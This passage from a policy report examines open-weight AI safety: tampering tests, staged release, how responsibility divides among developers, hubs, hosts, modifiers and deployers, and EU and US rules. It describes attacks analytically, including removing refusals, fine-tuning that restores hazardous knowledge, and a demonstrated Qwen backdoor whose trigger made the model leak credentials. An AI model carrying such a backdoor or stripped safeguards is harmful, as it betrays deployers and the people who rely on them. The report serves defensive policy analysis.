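Only OpenAI reported a tampering test, for gpt-oss. None of the ten developers mentioned tamper-resistant training or releasing a model in stages for safety. The reports for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the safeguards in the survey.

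The survey measures only the safety work that developers published, and they may have done more. It also predates Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4, which are much more capable than the models it covers. Still, a company choosing among the ten models had no published evidence of how nine of them would behave after an attacker altered them.

Developers have no standard test for how well a model's safeguards resist attack. Results change with the attacker's data, training settings and budget, and Casper and colleagues note that some researchers measure resistance in tokens, while others use steps, computing power or effort. If one developer reports that its model withstood 1,000 steps of a weak attack, and another reports that a stronger attack succeeded after 200, the second model might still be safer.

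Cost is another obstacle. OpenAI already had the staff, data and training software to imitate a wealthy attacker, but a university group publishing a small model would lack these. The group could still test its model against cheaper attacks that others could try after publication. Each attack in *Deep Ignorance* needed two processors for less than a day, and Casper and colleagues estimate that some attacks on resistant models may cost tens of dollars.

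### Releasing the model in stages

A developer that first offers a model as a service can use what it learns from customers and outside testers to correct problems before publishing the weights. If the testers find something serious, the developer can delay or cancel publication.

The planned intervals between opening a model as a service and publishing its weights have been short, at most 11 days for Kimi K3 and two weeks for GLM-5.3. Mistral AI released Mistral Large 3 as a service and as downloadable weights on the same day. For Mistral Large 4, it planned a three-week gap, opening the service on 6 October 2026 and announcing the weights for 27 October.

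A delay before publishing weights doesn't by itself show that a developer is using the time for safety. While the weights are private, only the developer can sell access to the model or choose which partners may. Z.ai at least gave a safety reason for its delay. A developer could make its purpose clearer by announcing in advance what it will test and which results would stop the release.

In two or three weeks, a developer can add refusal training or fix a badly written template, but it probably can't filter the pretraining data again. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter failed, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. Deciding to retrain would be especially hard for a company that has already announced a release date. It therefore makes sense to test the filter on smaller models first, and to use the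 interval before release mainly to look for remaining problems.

Monitoring a service also gives an incomplete picture of what people will do with the weights. Customers can try jailbreaks, but they can't fine-tune the model unless the developer offers that too. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer planning an open release could offer fine-tuning with few restrictions, to observe realistic misuse while it still controls the model. But an attacker who knows the weights will be released in three weeks may wait to avoid being watched.

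Some researchers are looking for options between a service and a full download. In a split deployment, users run part of the model on their own machines, and the developer keeps the remaining layers on its server. The developer can still cut off access because nobody can run the model without those layers. Users lose some speed because the two parts have to exchange data for every token. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the private layers. This is easy when the private part is small, but Casper and colleagues say researchers don't yet know how much harder it becomes for large models.

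Other proposals would tie a model to approved hardware, or encrypt the weights so that people could use them only with the developer's help. The hardware may be too expensive for smaller developers. Current encryption methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, while gpt-oss-120b has more than 100 billion. A developer that wants to test public use of a model that size before giving up control must still mainly run it as a service.

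## Dividing responsibility among developers, hubs, hosts, modifiers and deployers

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, some of the decisions about its safety pass to hubs, hosts, modifiers and deployers, and it becomes harder to say who should be held responsible for harm.

In *Responsibility follows control*, Drupal's founder Dries Buytaert proposes that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. His argument has three premises:

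1. Harm from an AI model passes through several decisions, such as whether to publish it, which tools to connect it to and what to ask it to do.
2. Different parties control those decisions.
3. A party that controls a decision is responsible for it.

It follows that several parties can share responsibility for the same harm.

Buytaert gives the example of an agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, proposing to delete an article from a website. The people who built the website's software decided whether the agent may delete anything, and whether deletions can be undone and are recorded. If a newspaper lost its archive this way, the model's developer might share the blame for training the model badly, but the newspaper let the agent delete articles without a person's approval.

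The third premise is a moral claim and needs some qualification. A hospital controls its decision to install a model, but it is hardly to blame for a flaw that no reasonable check would have found. Buytaert accepts that control isn't the only thing that matters, and uses it to identify who could still have changed the outcome.

He also thinks rules should follow the same pattern. He once wanted software regulation to work like drug approval, but now prefers to compare it with car regulation, because regulators approve drugs for particular uses and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. Carmakers must meet safety standards and drivers must pass a test. In many American states, a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

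*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang), from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists 15 safeguards and the parties best placed to carry out each one. It draws on a workshop that the organisation held with GitHub in April 2024. To limit sexual images made without the subject's consent, for example, developers can screen the training data, modifiers can add filters, and hubs can enforce rules against models made to produce them. Companies that build apps can let people report abuse, and social networks can limit the spread of the images.

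### Blame, liability and the power to act

A party can be morally responsible for harm without being legally liable for it, and it can be either even after it has lost the power to stop the harm. Suppose a developer publishes a model after careless testing, and a criminal uses a private copy in a crime two years later. The developer can't stop the criminal, but it may still deserve blame for the release. Whether it has to compensate the victims depends on the law.

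Contracts can also make a party liable for harm even if it doesn't control how the model is used. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns that companies running open-weight models themselves may have no indemnity (a promise to cover their losses) from the developer if the model's output infringes copyright, discriminates or is wrong. Many hosted services offer some such protection. An indemnity changes who pays for a mistake, but a deployer that used the output without checking it could still have prevented the harm.

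### When the developer chose to give up control

One objection to Buytaert's principle is that a developer could escape responsibility by giving up control. A developer that publishes a model's weights knows that people will remove the model's refusals, because they have done so with earlier models. It chose to publish anyway, so it shouldn't be able to use its lack of control as an excuse.

Buytaert can reply that the developer did control the decision to publish. It should therefore answer for what it could reasonably foresee at that point, including tampering. OpenAI accounted for this risk when it tested versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed. A developer that tested only the original model would have ignored a foreseeable risk.

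Many developers do badly by this standard. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria the paper proposed for such models, and most met none.

Foreseeability alone can't settle who is responsible, because the developer of any capable model can foresee that somebody will use it for fraud, just as a telephone maker can foresee fraud by phone. Responsibility also depends on how bad the harm could be and how much the release adds to what criminals can already do. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if there was clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other existing tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully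 reduce the danger. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparable. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached this level, but he believed one eventually would.

His test works better for governments than for developers judging their own conduct. A government has good reason not to impose a ban that would only send people to another country's model. But if every developer excuses itself because a rival is about to publish something similar, they can all contribute to a danger for which none accepts responsibility. Comparing models with existing tools also lets risk build up gradually, as Wallace and colleagues warned.

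### When everyone has only some of the control

Dividing control among many parties may also leave nobody accountable. Suppose a company's customer service assistant gives a teenager instructions for making a weapon. The developer had trained the model to refuse such requests. A modifier then removed the refusals for research and never recommended the model for public use. The hub only stored the file, and the company assumed that somebody had tested it.

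Srikumar and colleagues cite studies suggesting that responsibility can end up with no one, because the parties have different incentives and know different things. Poor documentation makes the problem worse. They observe that a closed provider fills many of the roles itself, which may make it easier to hold someone accountable but also concentrates control and limits what outsiders can see.

Defenders of shared responsibility argue that one party's failure doesn't excuse another's. In the example, the company is responsible for putting an untested model in front of teenagers, whatever the modifier did. The modifier is also responsible if it didn't say clearly that it had removed the refusals.

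Dividing responsibility works only if the parties agree in advance who will do each job. If four parties each have a 50% chance of spotting a dangerous model and they all check independently, the chance that at least one will spot it is about 94%. If three of them don't check because they assume someone else has, the chance falls to 50%. Srikumar and colleagues try to avoid this by naming primary and secondary actors. For example, developers have the main responsibility for safety tests, while modifiers and app developers support them. These assignments are voluntary, though, and a party that hasn't heard of the workshop that produced them won't know it has a role.

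### When the misuser has the most control

A criminal with a private copy of a model controls everything about how it runs. Buytaert's principle correctly places the blame for deliberate misuse on the criminal, but giving criminals a duty to prevent misuse won't stop them from misusing the model.

Someone else has to prevent the harm. The developer could act before publishing the weights, and a hub could refuse to distribute a version made for crime. Srikumar and colleagues distinguish misuse from reckless use, where someone causes harm through ignorance. Better instructions can help a reckless user. For deliberate misuse, they think governments may also need measures outside AI, such as security rules in biological laboratories.

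The comparison with bars depends on what the seller can see. Bar staff can see that a customer is drunk. A host can sometimes see that a customer is planning a fraud, but a developer that published the weights last year can't see the person running a copy today. The comparison therefore supports a continuing duty much more strongly for hosts than for developers of open-weight models. It is little help in deciding whether the developer should have published the model.

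### One fraud under four arrangements

A fraudster might use a model to write messages that seem to come from a bank and to answer people who reply. Where the model runs determines who can intervene.

| Arrangement | Who can see the requests | Who can refuse them | Who can cut him off | Who can correct the model he uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | The developer, with its cloud partner | The developer, through training and filters | The developer | The developer |
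| Open-weight model on its developer's service | The developer | The developer, through training and filters | The developer, but he can switch to a host or a private copy | The developer, on its service |
| Open-weight model on another company's servers | The host | The host, through filters; the developer, only through earlier training | The host, but he can switch to another host or a private copy | The host |
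| Private copy | Only the fraudster | The developer, only through earlier training, which he can undo | Nobody | Only the fraudster |

A host may not notice the fraud, since real banks write to their customers too. But if the bank complains and supplies the messages, the host can search for the account. A host that ignores the complaint becomes responsible for letting the fraud continue, even if it had done nothing wrong until then.

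A deployer may also be able to stop the fraudster. If he uses a marketing product built on the model, the company that sells the product can see what he writes and close his account. This is true even if the company runs a private copy of the model on its own machines, because the company holds the copy and the fraudster is only its customer.

When a fraudster has his own copy of a model, the people best placed to stop him may have nothing to do with AI. An email provider can block his messages, and a bank can warn its customers or delay suspicious payments. They can do this whether the model is open or closed.

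### What hubs do

A hub doesn't see how people use models after downloading them, but it controls which models they can find there and what they learn about them. Buytaert would make hubs responsible for a file's provenance (where it came from) and for checking that nobody has tampered with it.

Hubs can control the models they host in three main ways. They can scan uploaded files for malicious code, require people to accept a model's terms or wait for approval before downloading it, and remove a model or disable access to it.

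An incident on Hugging Face, the largest hub, shows why scanning is not enough. In spring 2026 someone uploaded an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and hides personal information in text. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the imitation copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and came with a program that stole passwords and other data from Windows computers. The imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours.

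Hugging Face disabled access to the file, but the list had already helped to advertise it. The attackers probably inflated the number of downloads to make the model look trustworthy, so there may have been far fewer victims than downloads. The security company HiddenLayer then found six more uploads with a similar malicious program, some using the names of well-known models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

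Developers have often distributed models in a format called Pickle, which can run hidden code as soon as someone opens the file. Help Net Security reports that researchers at F5 Labs, part of a security company, therefore advise people not to treat a hub's scan as a guarantee of safety.

Hugging Face hosts thousands of models that don't refuse harmful requests, and a scanner that looks for malicious code won't flag them. Deciding whether to remove them is harder than deciding whether to remove malware, because some have legitimate uses. Requiring users to request access before downloading them could be a reasonable compromise, although anyone who gets access can upload the model elsewhere.

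Srikumar and colleagues suggest that hubs could review a model's documentation before the model goes online, checking whether the uploader has described the training data, the tests and the likely misuses. This would have given Hugging Face a chance to catch the imitation, but its documentation had been copied from a real model and might have passed. Prior review would also slow down developers who upload new versions frequently. And it might turn the hub from a neutral platform into a publisher, which could make it more responsible for everything it accepts.

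### What hosts do

A host has much more control than a hub because it runs the model. Srikumar and colleagues note that a host can monitor use much as a company that builds apps can.

Some hosts also examine models before offering them. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* describes how Microsoft checks prominent models in its catalogue for malicious code, hidden backdoors and tampering. Microsoft says it also ran safety evaluations on DeepSeek R1 and had testers attack the model before offering it.

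Microsoft acknowledges that no scan can find every malicious action. It tells customers to decide for themselves whether to trust a model's developer, as they would with any other outside software. This is sensible advice, but it is reasonable for Microsoft to keep some of the responsibility. It chose to list the model, earns money when customers use it, and has run checks on it that a small customer can't repeat.

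A host that checks a model before listing it still needs filters and people who investigate abuse, because the check doesn't stop customers from misusing the model later. A host that has a usage policy but lacks these safeguards relies on customers to follow the policy voluntarily. Even a developer that hosts its own model may do little to prevent misuse, as SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's service suggested.

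Competition probably discourages hosts from doing more. Several companies can sell access to the same weights, so they compete largely on price and speed. A host that pays for investigators has higher costs, and a customer who dislikes its filters can get the same model elsewhere. Closed providers also lose customers to more permissive rivals, but those customers have to switch to a different model. A minimum standard for all hosts would reduce this pressure, although it wouldn't apply to private copies.

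### What modifiers do

Whoever modifies a model knows what they changed, while the original developer may never hear of the new version, so the modifier is the natural party to test and describe it.

Many modifiers, such as those who publish abliterated versions on Hugging Face, deliberately make models less safe. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A person who publishes a model for that purpose shares responsibility with those who use it, and has a much weaker excuse than the original model's developer.

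Other modifiers weaken safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware can all damage its safeguards without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. A modifier that tests only those tasks will miss the damage. Running the same safety tests before and after the change would often reveal it, and would cost much less than training the model did.

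A licence that forbids some modifications may be unenforceable even when the developer can identify the modifier. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights at all, as @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* notes in its report on a study by the analyst firm RedMonk. If copyright doesn't cover them, a developer may have to rely on contract terms that someone who gets the file from a third party never accepted.

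### What deployers take on

A company that downloads a model decides when to update it. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* presents this control as a major advantage. Under Buytaert's principle, it also makes the company responsible for replacing a version that is no longer safe.

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced joint guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia for companies that deploy open-weight models. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories, which include cybersecurity, data protection and bias, and then into 30 narrower types. According to Help Net Security, the two companies recommend that deployers "establish provenance before behavior", meaning that they should find out which model they have before testing what it does.

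A developer can use a secret key to add a digital signature to a model file, and anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the file hasn't changed since. An attacker who replaces the file and its description on a website still can't produce the developer's signature without the secret key. Microsoft and Nvidia advise deployers to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an unresolved risk.

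If OpenAI signed the real Privacy Filter, a company that checked for its signature would have rejected the imitation. But a signature doesn't show that the developer trained the model honestly or tested it well. It also stops matching when a modifier changes the weights. The modifier can sign the new version, but the deployer then has to decide whether to trust the modifier as well.

After checking where the model came from, the deployer should test it and add several layers of controls, such as filters, limits on access and human review. Microsoft and Nvidia also advise deployers to keep watching for newly reported vulnerabilities and for changes in the places that distribute the model. Attackers can read the same reports, so a deployer that learns of a weakness has to act quickly.

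Both companies have a commercial interest here. Microsoft earns money when customers run models on its cloud, and The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* argues that this explains its support for open weights. Nvidia sells the processors and is buying Hugging Face. Guidance that gives most of the work to deployers benefits companies that develop, distribute or host the models. Still, much of the advice would be sound whoever gave it, and it does not make open-weight models look effortless to use.

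Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* similarly argues that safety depends on permissions, guardrails and logs as well as on whether the weights are open. This is true for a company that wants to use a model safely, but much less true for someone who wants to cause harm with a private copy, since that person chooses the permissions and can delete the logs.

### A hidden backdoor in Qwen

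A deployer can follow its usual security procedures and still install a sabotaged model. The security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated this by hiding a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The altered model behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared. When the researchers ran it through OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, the trigger caused the model to hand over a project's credentials, which could give an attacker access to a deployer's systems.

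The researchers warned that almost nothing companies run today would detect such a backdoor. An ordinary safety test is unlikely to include the trigger, so the altered model could pass it with the same score as the original. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing only about 0.02% of a model's weights.

All of these were demonstrations. *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Microsoft Research also showed such an attack could work, but said nobody had yet spotted it in real use. This is only moderately reassuring, because a good backdoor would be hard to spot.

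A signature would protect a deployer against changes made after Alibaba published the model, but not against sabotage before Alibaba signed it. In that case, the deployer's best protection is to limit what the model can reach. A model that summarises public documents on an isolated machine has no credentials to leak. The deployer controls the model's permissions even when it can't find a backdoor, so it is fair to hold the deployer responsible for those permissions.

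Customers of closed models also face risks from other people's software. On 29 October 2026, a malicious version of the extension that connects Anthropic's Claude Code to certain programming tools was available for about 11 hours. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that this version was designed to give attackers lasting access to programmers' computers. Cursor, which had offered the extension in its marketplace, said at most 5,000 of its users were affected and that it planned to contact them.

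Anthropic hadn't made the malicious version, and Cursor found no evidence of a problem with the official distribution. Anthropic's control over Claude's weights didn't prevent the attack, because the attackers had changed the software around the model. A company that chooses a closed model can leave the integrity of the weights to the provider, but it still has to check the tools it installs to use the model.

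### Whether small deployers can carry these duties

A dental practice can't employ people to check signatures, test models and watch for new vulnerabilities, as a large bank can. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that safety measures for a particular use can be expensive to develop and maintain, especially for smaller organisations.

Savings from cheaper models may pay for some of this work, but mainly in large companies. Cybernews reports that the online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models. If the closed tools had cost, say, $200 per engineer each month, Revolut would save $360,000 a month, enough to pay for a security team. A firm with ten engineers would save $1,800 a month, which might buy a day or two of a specialist's time.

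Shared tools can reduce the cost. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia launched Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools for testing models and reducing their risks. Nvidia developed it with Microsoft and other companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis also uses the risk categories from the October guidance in a public index that compares open-weight and closed models. The index tests models on legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. Harmonic Security's *Introducing RiskRubric* describes another public leaderboard, which grades models on six subjects, including privacy and security.

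A small company could use these scores to avoid a badly protected model. But a score applies only to the version tested, and the company may have downloaded a different one. A public index also can't show whether the company has given the model access to patient records it doesn't need. Somebody in the company still has to decide which records the model can access, though this takes less expertise than testing a model for dangerous knowledge.

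Many small organisations will use a host. RedMonk considers Kimi K3 too large to run locally in practice, so a ten-person firm that wants it will probably rent access. The host can check the model file, install fixes and run filters for thousands of customers at once. The firm remains responsible for what it connects to the model and how it uses its answers, but it shouldn't have to repeat the host's work.

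It makes sense to ask more of a deployer as the possible harm increases. A shop that uses a model to draft product descriptions, and has an employee read each one, doesn't need a security team. A clinic that lets a model recommend doses needs proper tests and someone who can respond when a test fails. If the clinic is too small to afford these, that is a reason to use a service that includes them or to leave recommending doses to people.

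## How laws and government programmes assign the duties

Buytaert would give each duty to whoever controls the decision it concerns. Lawmakers have mostly put duties on the developer at release, when open and closed developers have the same control over a model. Release type matters more for duties that continue afterwards, such as watching for misuse or withdrawing a model, because a developer that has published the weights can only partly fulfil them.

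### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, which is a model that can do many different tasks. The provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the European market under its own name. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally treat a language model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (individual calculations). Uploading the weights to a public hub can count as placing a model on the market, and the provider can be based anywhere, so the Act can apply to Moonshot as well as Mistral.

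Article 53 requires these providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

An open model can be exempt from the two documentation duties. To qualify, the provider must use a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The training data can stay secret, although the provider still has to publish the summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider loses the exemption if it charges for the model, forbids commercial use or makes very large users ask for a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences include that last condition, so the Llama models don't qualify even though their weights are public.

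The exemption spares open developers some paperwork because outsiders can examine published weights themselves. It has little to do with misuse, since the Act requires providers to test for severe risks only if their models have "systemic risk", and open models in that group lose the exemption.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training compute is:

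operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

The compute estimate includes only the weights that a model uses for each token. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold of 10²⁵. DeepSeek v3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported better results for v3 than for the Llama model on most tests. Compute is easy to measure, but a compute threshold can miss an efficient open-weight model. The Commission can still designate such a model using other evidence, such as its abilities and number of users.

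Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test it, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce the risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. An open developer can test its model just as well as a closed developer can, but it will have more trouble tracking incidents that involve private copies.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

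Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the new version. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original has systemic risk. The new provider has to document its own changes but not the whole original model.

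The test excludes most people who fine-tune models, as the Commission intended. A hobbyist who adapts a model to write recipes shouldn't have to take on a provider's duties. But the changes that matter most for safety can require very little training. In *Deep Ignorance*, the attack that taught a filtered model hazardous biology used less than 0.06% as much text as the original training. If someone did the same to a much larger model, they would use less than a five-hundredth of the computing power at which a modifier becomes a provider. Removing refusals also takes little computing power, so people who publish abliterated models will rarely have a provider's duties.

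A developer may clearly exclude Europe from its model's licence. Under the guidelines, if another company builds that model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. It must then provide documentation for a model it didn't train. It could have avoided this by choosing another model, but it may have trouble getting the information from the developer.

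### What the Code of Practice asks for after release

The Act leaves much of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can follow to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release. They read the Code as encouraging open developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

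The Code still expects some monitoring. It suggests analysing logs, which an open developer can do only on its own service. It also suggests collecting reports from users, paying people who find flaws, and searching public forums and code repositories for signs of misuse, all of which an open developer can do. Searching forums would probably have led OpenAI to the abliterated versions of gpt-oss soon after people published them.

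Signatories must also choose safeguards that suit how they plan to release the model and that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. This standard is hard to meet for open-weight models, and a developer that relied on refusal training alone would have trouble showing that it had followed the Code.

Signatories to the Code promise to protect a model's weights against theft only until they publish or securely delete them. The commitment also does not apply to any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, which makes sense if a thief could download the better model for free. Each release of a strong open-weight model can therefore relax the security duties of closed developers with weaker models.

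Mistral was among the companies that committed to the Code, while Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and has to show in some other way that it does.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until a year later. It can now demand information, test models itself, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

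The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A closed provider could comply within hours, but an open developer could comply only partly. For an open model, the order would be most effective soon after release, before many people had downloaded it. Judging by the case of WizardLM-2, this period may last only a few hours.

### Product liability in the EU

The AI Act mostly aims to prevent harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets out who must pay compensation when a defective product injures someone, damages their private property or destroys their personal data. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and for the first time it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

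The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small model on a hub would probably qualify. It is less clear how courts will treat a company like Alibaba, which gives away Qwen's weights and sells computing services to people who run them. The directive doesn't mention weights, but it classes source code as information rather than a product, and a developer might argue that weights are information too.

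If a software company builds a dosing tool on a volunteer's open model and the tool gives a patient the wrong dose, the company is liable because it sold the finished product, even if the fault lay in the model. The volunteer is not liable. If the company had used a commercial provider's closed model, the patient might be able to claim against both the company and the provider.

Control matters most for updates. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first sold the product. It loses that defence if the defect was within its control and came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Control includes the ability to supply updates, which the provider of a closed model clearly has, so it can be liable for leaving a dangerous flaw unfixed.

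The developer of an open-weight model can at least publish a corrected version, so a court might hold it liable if it knew of a flaw and did nothing. But under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer isn't liable when the owner fails to install an update the manufacturer offered. If a hospital ignored a corrected version for six months, its patients would have a weak claim against the developer.

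Publishing weights limits a developer's liability for later events but does not remove its liability for defects present at release. A company that substantially changes a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, counts as the manufacturer of the changed product. Whether a change is substantial depends on how it affects the product, not on how much computing power it took, so a modifier can be liable for a change that used too little compute to meet the AI Act's test.

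The directive will do little about deliberate misuse. If a fraudster uses a private copy of a model to steal someone's money, the victim will find it hard to show that the model was defective, and the directive does not cover lost money.

### The American testing programme

The United States has no federal law that assigns general safety duties to AI developers. The country's testing programme is based on an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

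The order tells agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are strong enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can give the government access for up to 30 days before offering them to other trusted partners, and can help choose which partners get early access.

The order does not mention open weights, and none of these steps requires control over a model after release. The order rules out using the programme to create a compulsory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models, which is broad enough to include publishing weights. It binds federal agencies but not developers. It also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, whether they use a closed service or a private copy of a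 model.

At a closed meeting on 4 August, officials presented AI companies with the framework for carrying out the order. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so the public knows its contents only from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

The reports all describe an exemption for open-weight models, but they differ on which models it covers. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, described an exemption for open models from American companies such as Nvidia. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reported that officials had told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face testing under the framework.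 *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described an exemption for open models in general.

These accounts are compatible if the framework covers only closed American models, as Ramkumar describes it. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the exempt open-weight models might have to undergo review later if their abilities improve sharply.

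Even among closed models, it is unclear which ones the framework covers. It applies to those with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities, a term that Ramkumar reports companies and officials could interpret differently. His sources expected the framework to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. Submitting a model is voluntary, but executives told him that skipping the review would be risky because someone might raise safety concerns afterwards.

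Exempting open-weight models looks odd from a safety point of view, because testing before release is most useful when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards.

Several practical arguments support the exemption. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so the government will often have seen similar abilities already. Officials can't easily make a Chinese company submit its model, but they can download the weights without asking once they are published, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" and that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours, The Straits Times reports. But downloading a model after release doesn't give defenders the early warning that a test before release would, and the first argument would no longer hold if an open-weight model ever led the field.

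The US government can also act against a model when no law requires testing, as it did in June with the export controls on Fable 5. But such an order can't stop copies of weights that are already public from circulating.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of control: internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest.

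The accord does not distinguish between open and closed models. It commits each company to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Google, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia have all published the weights of some models. They can monitor these models during training and on their own services, but not on other people's machines. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's monitoring works as planned without learning anything about the copies other people run.

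According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed at a meeting with officials on 3 December that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put the internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim for the board committees to hold their first compliance reviews by then.

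Each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so two companies could both pass while their auditors looked for different things. The signatories have promised to meet regularly and agree on standards, which may reduce this problem.

The accord is voluntary and doesn't cover Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral, which never signed it. It may still affect later rules. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that in October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials. They are to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days of the Force's creation.

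### Bills before Congress

All the bills below are proposals. Any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The American AI Security Act, introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026, would make government testing compulsory. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to the models the bill covers before first release, along with information about their training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats, and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

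An open developer could comply with all of this before publication. But a better filter would do little for an open-weight model, so the NSA would have to recommend changing the weights or advise against publishing them.

The bill would also require a new review before anyone deploys a substantially modified model. This works when the developer makes the change. If an outsider makes it, the requirement's effect depends largely on whether the final rules count that person as a developer, and the government would first have to identify them.

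Gottheimer's other bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. It would regulate the deployer. An agency controls what it installs, so it can obey the ban even if a Chinese developer ignores American law.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in June, would give developers more duties as they get larger. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains that large developers would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan would include how they protect their weights and decide on deployment. According to PolicyRisk, the bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in one incident. The largest developers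 would also need continuing assessments by licensed outside organisations, according to BillTrack50.

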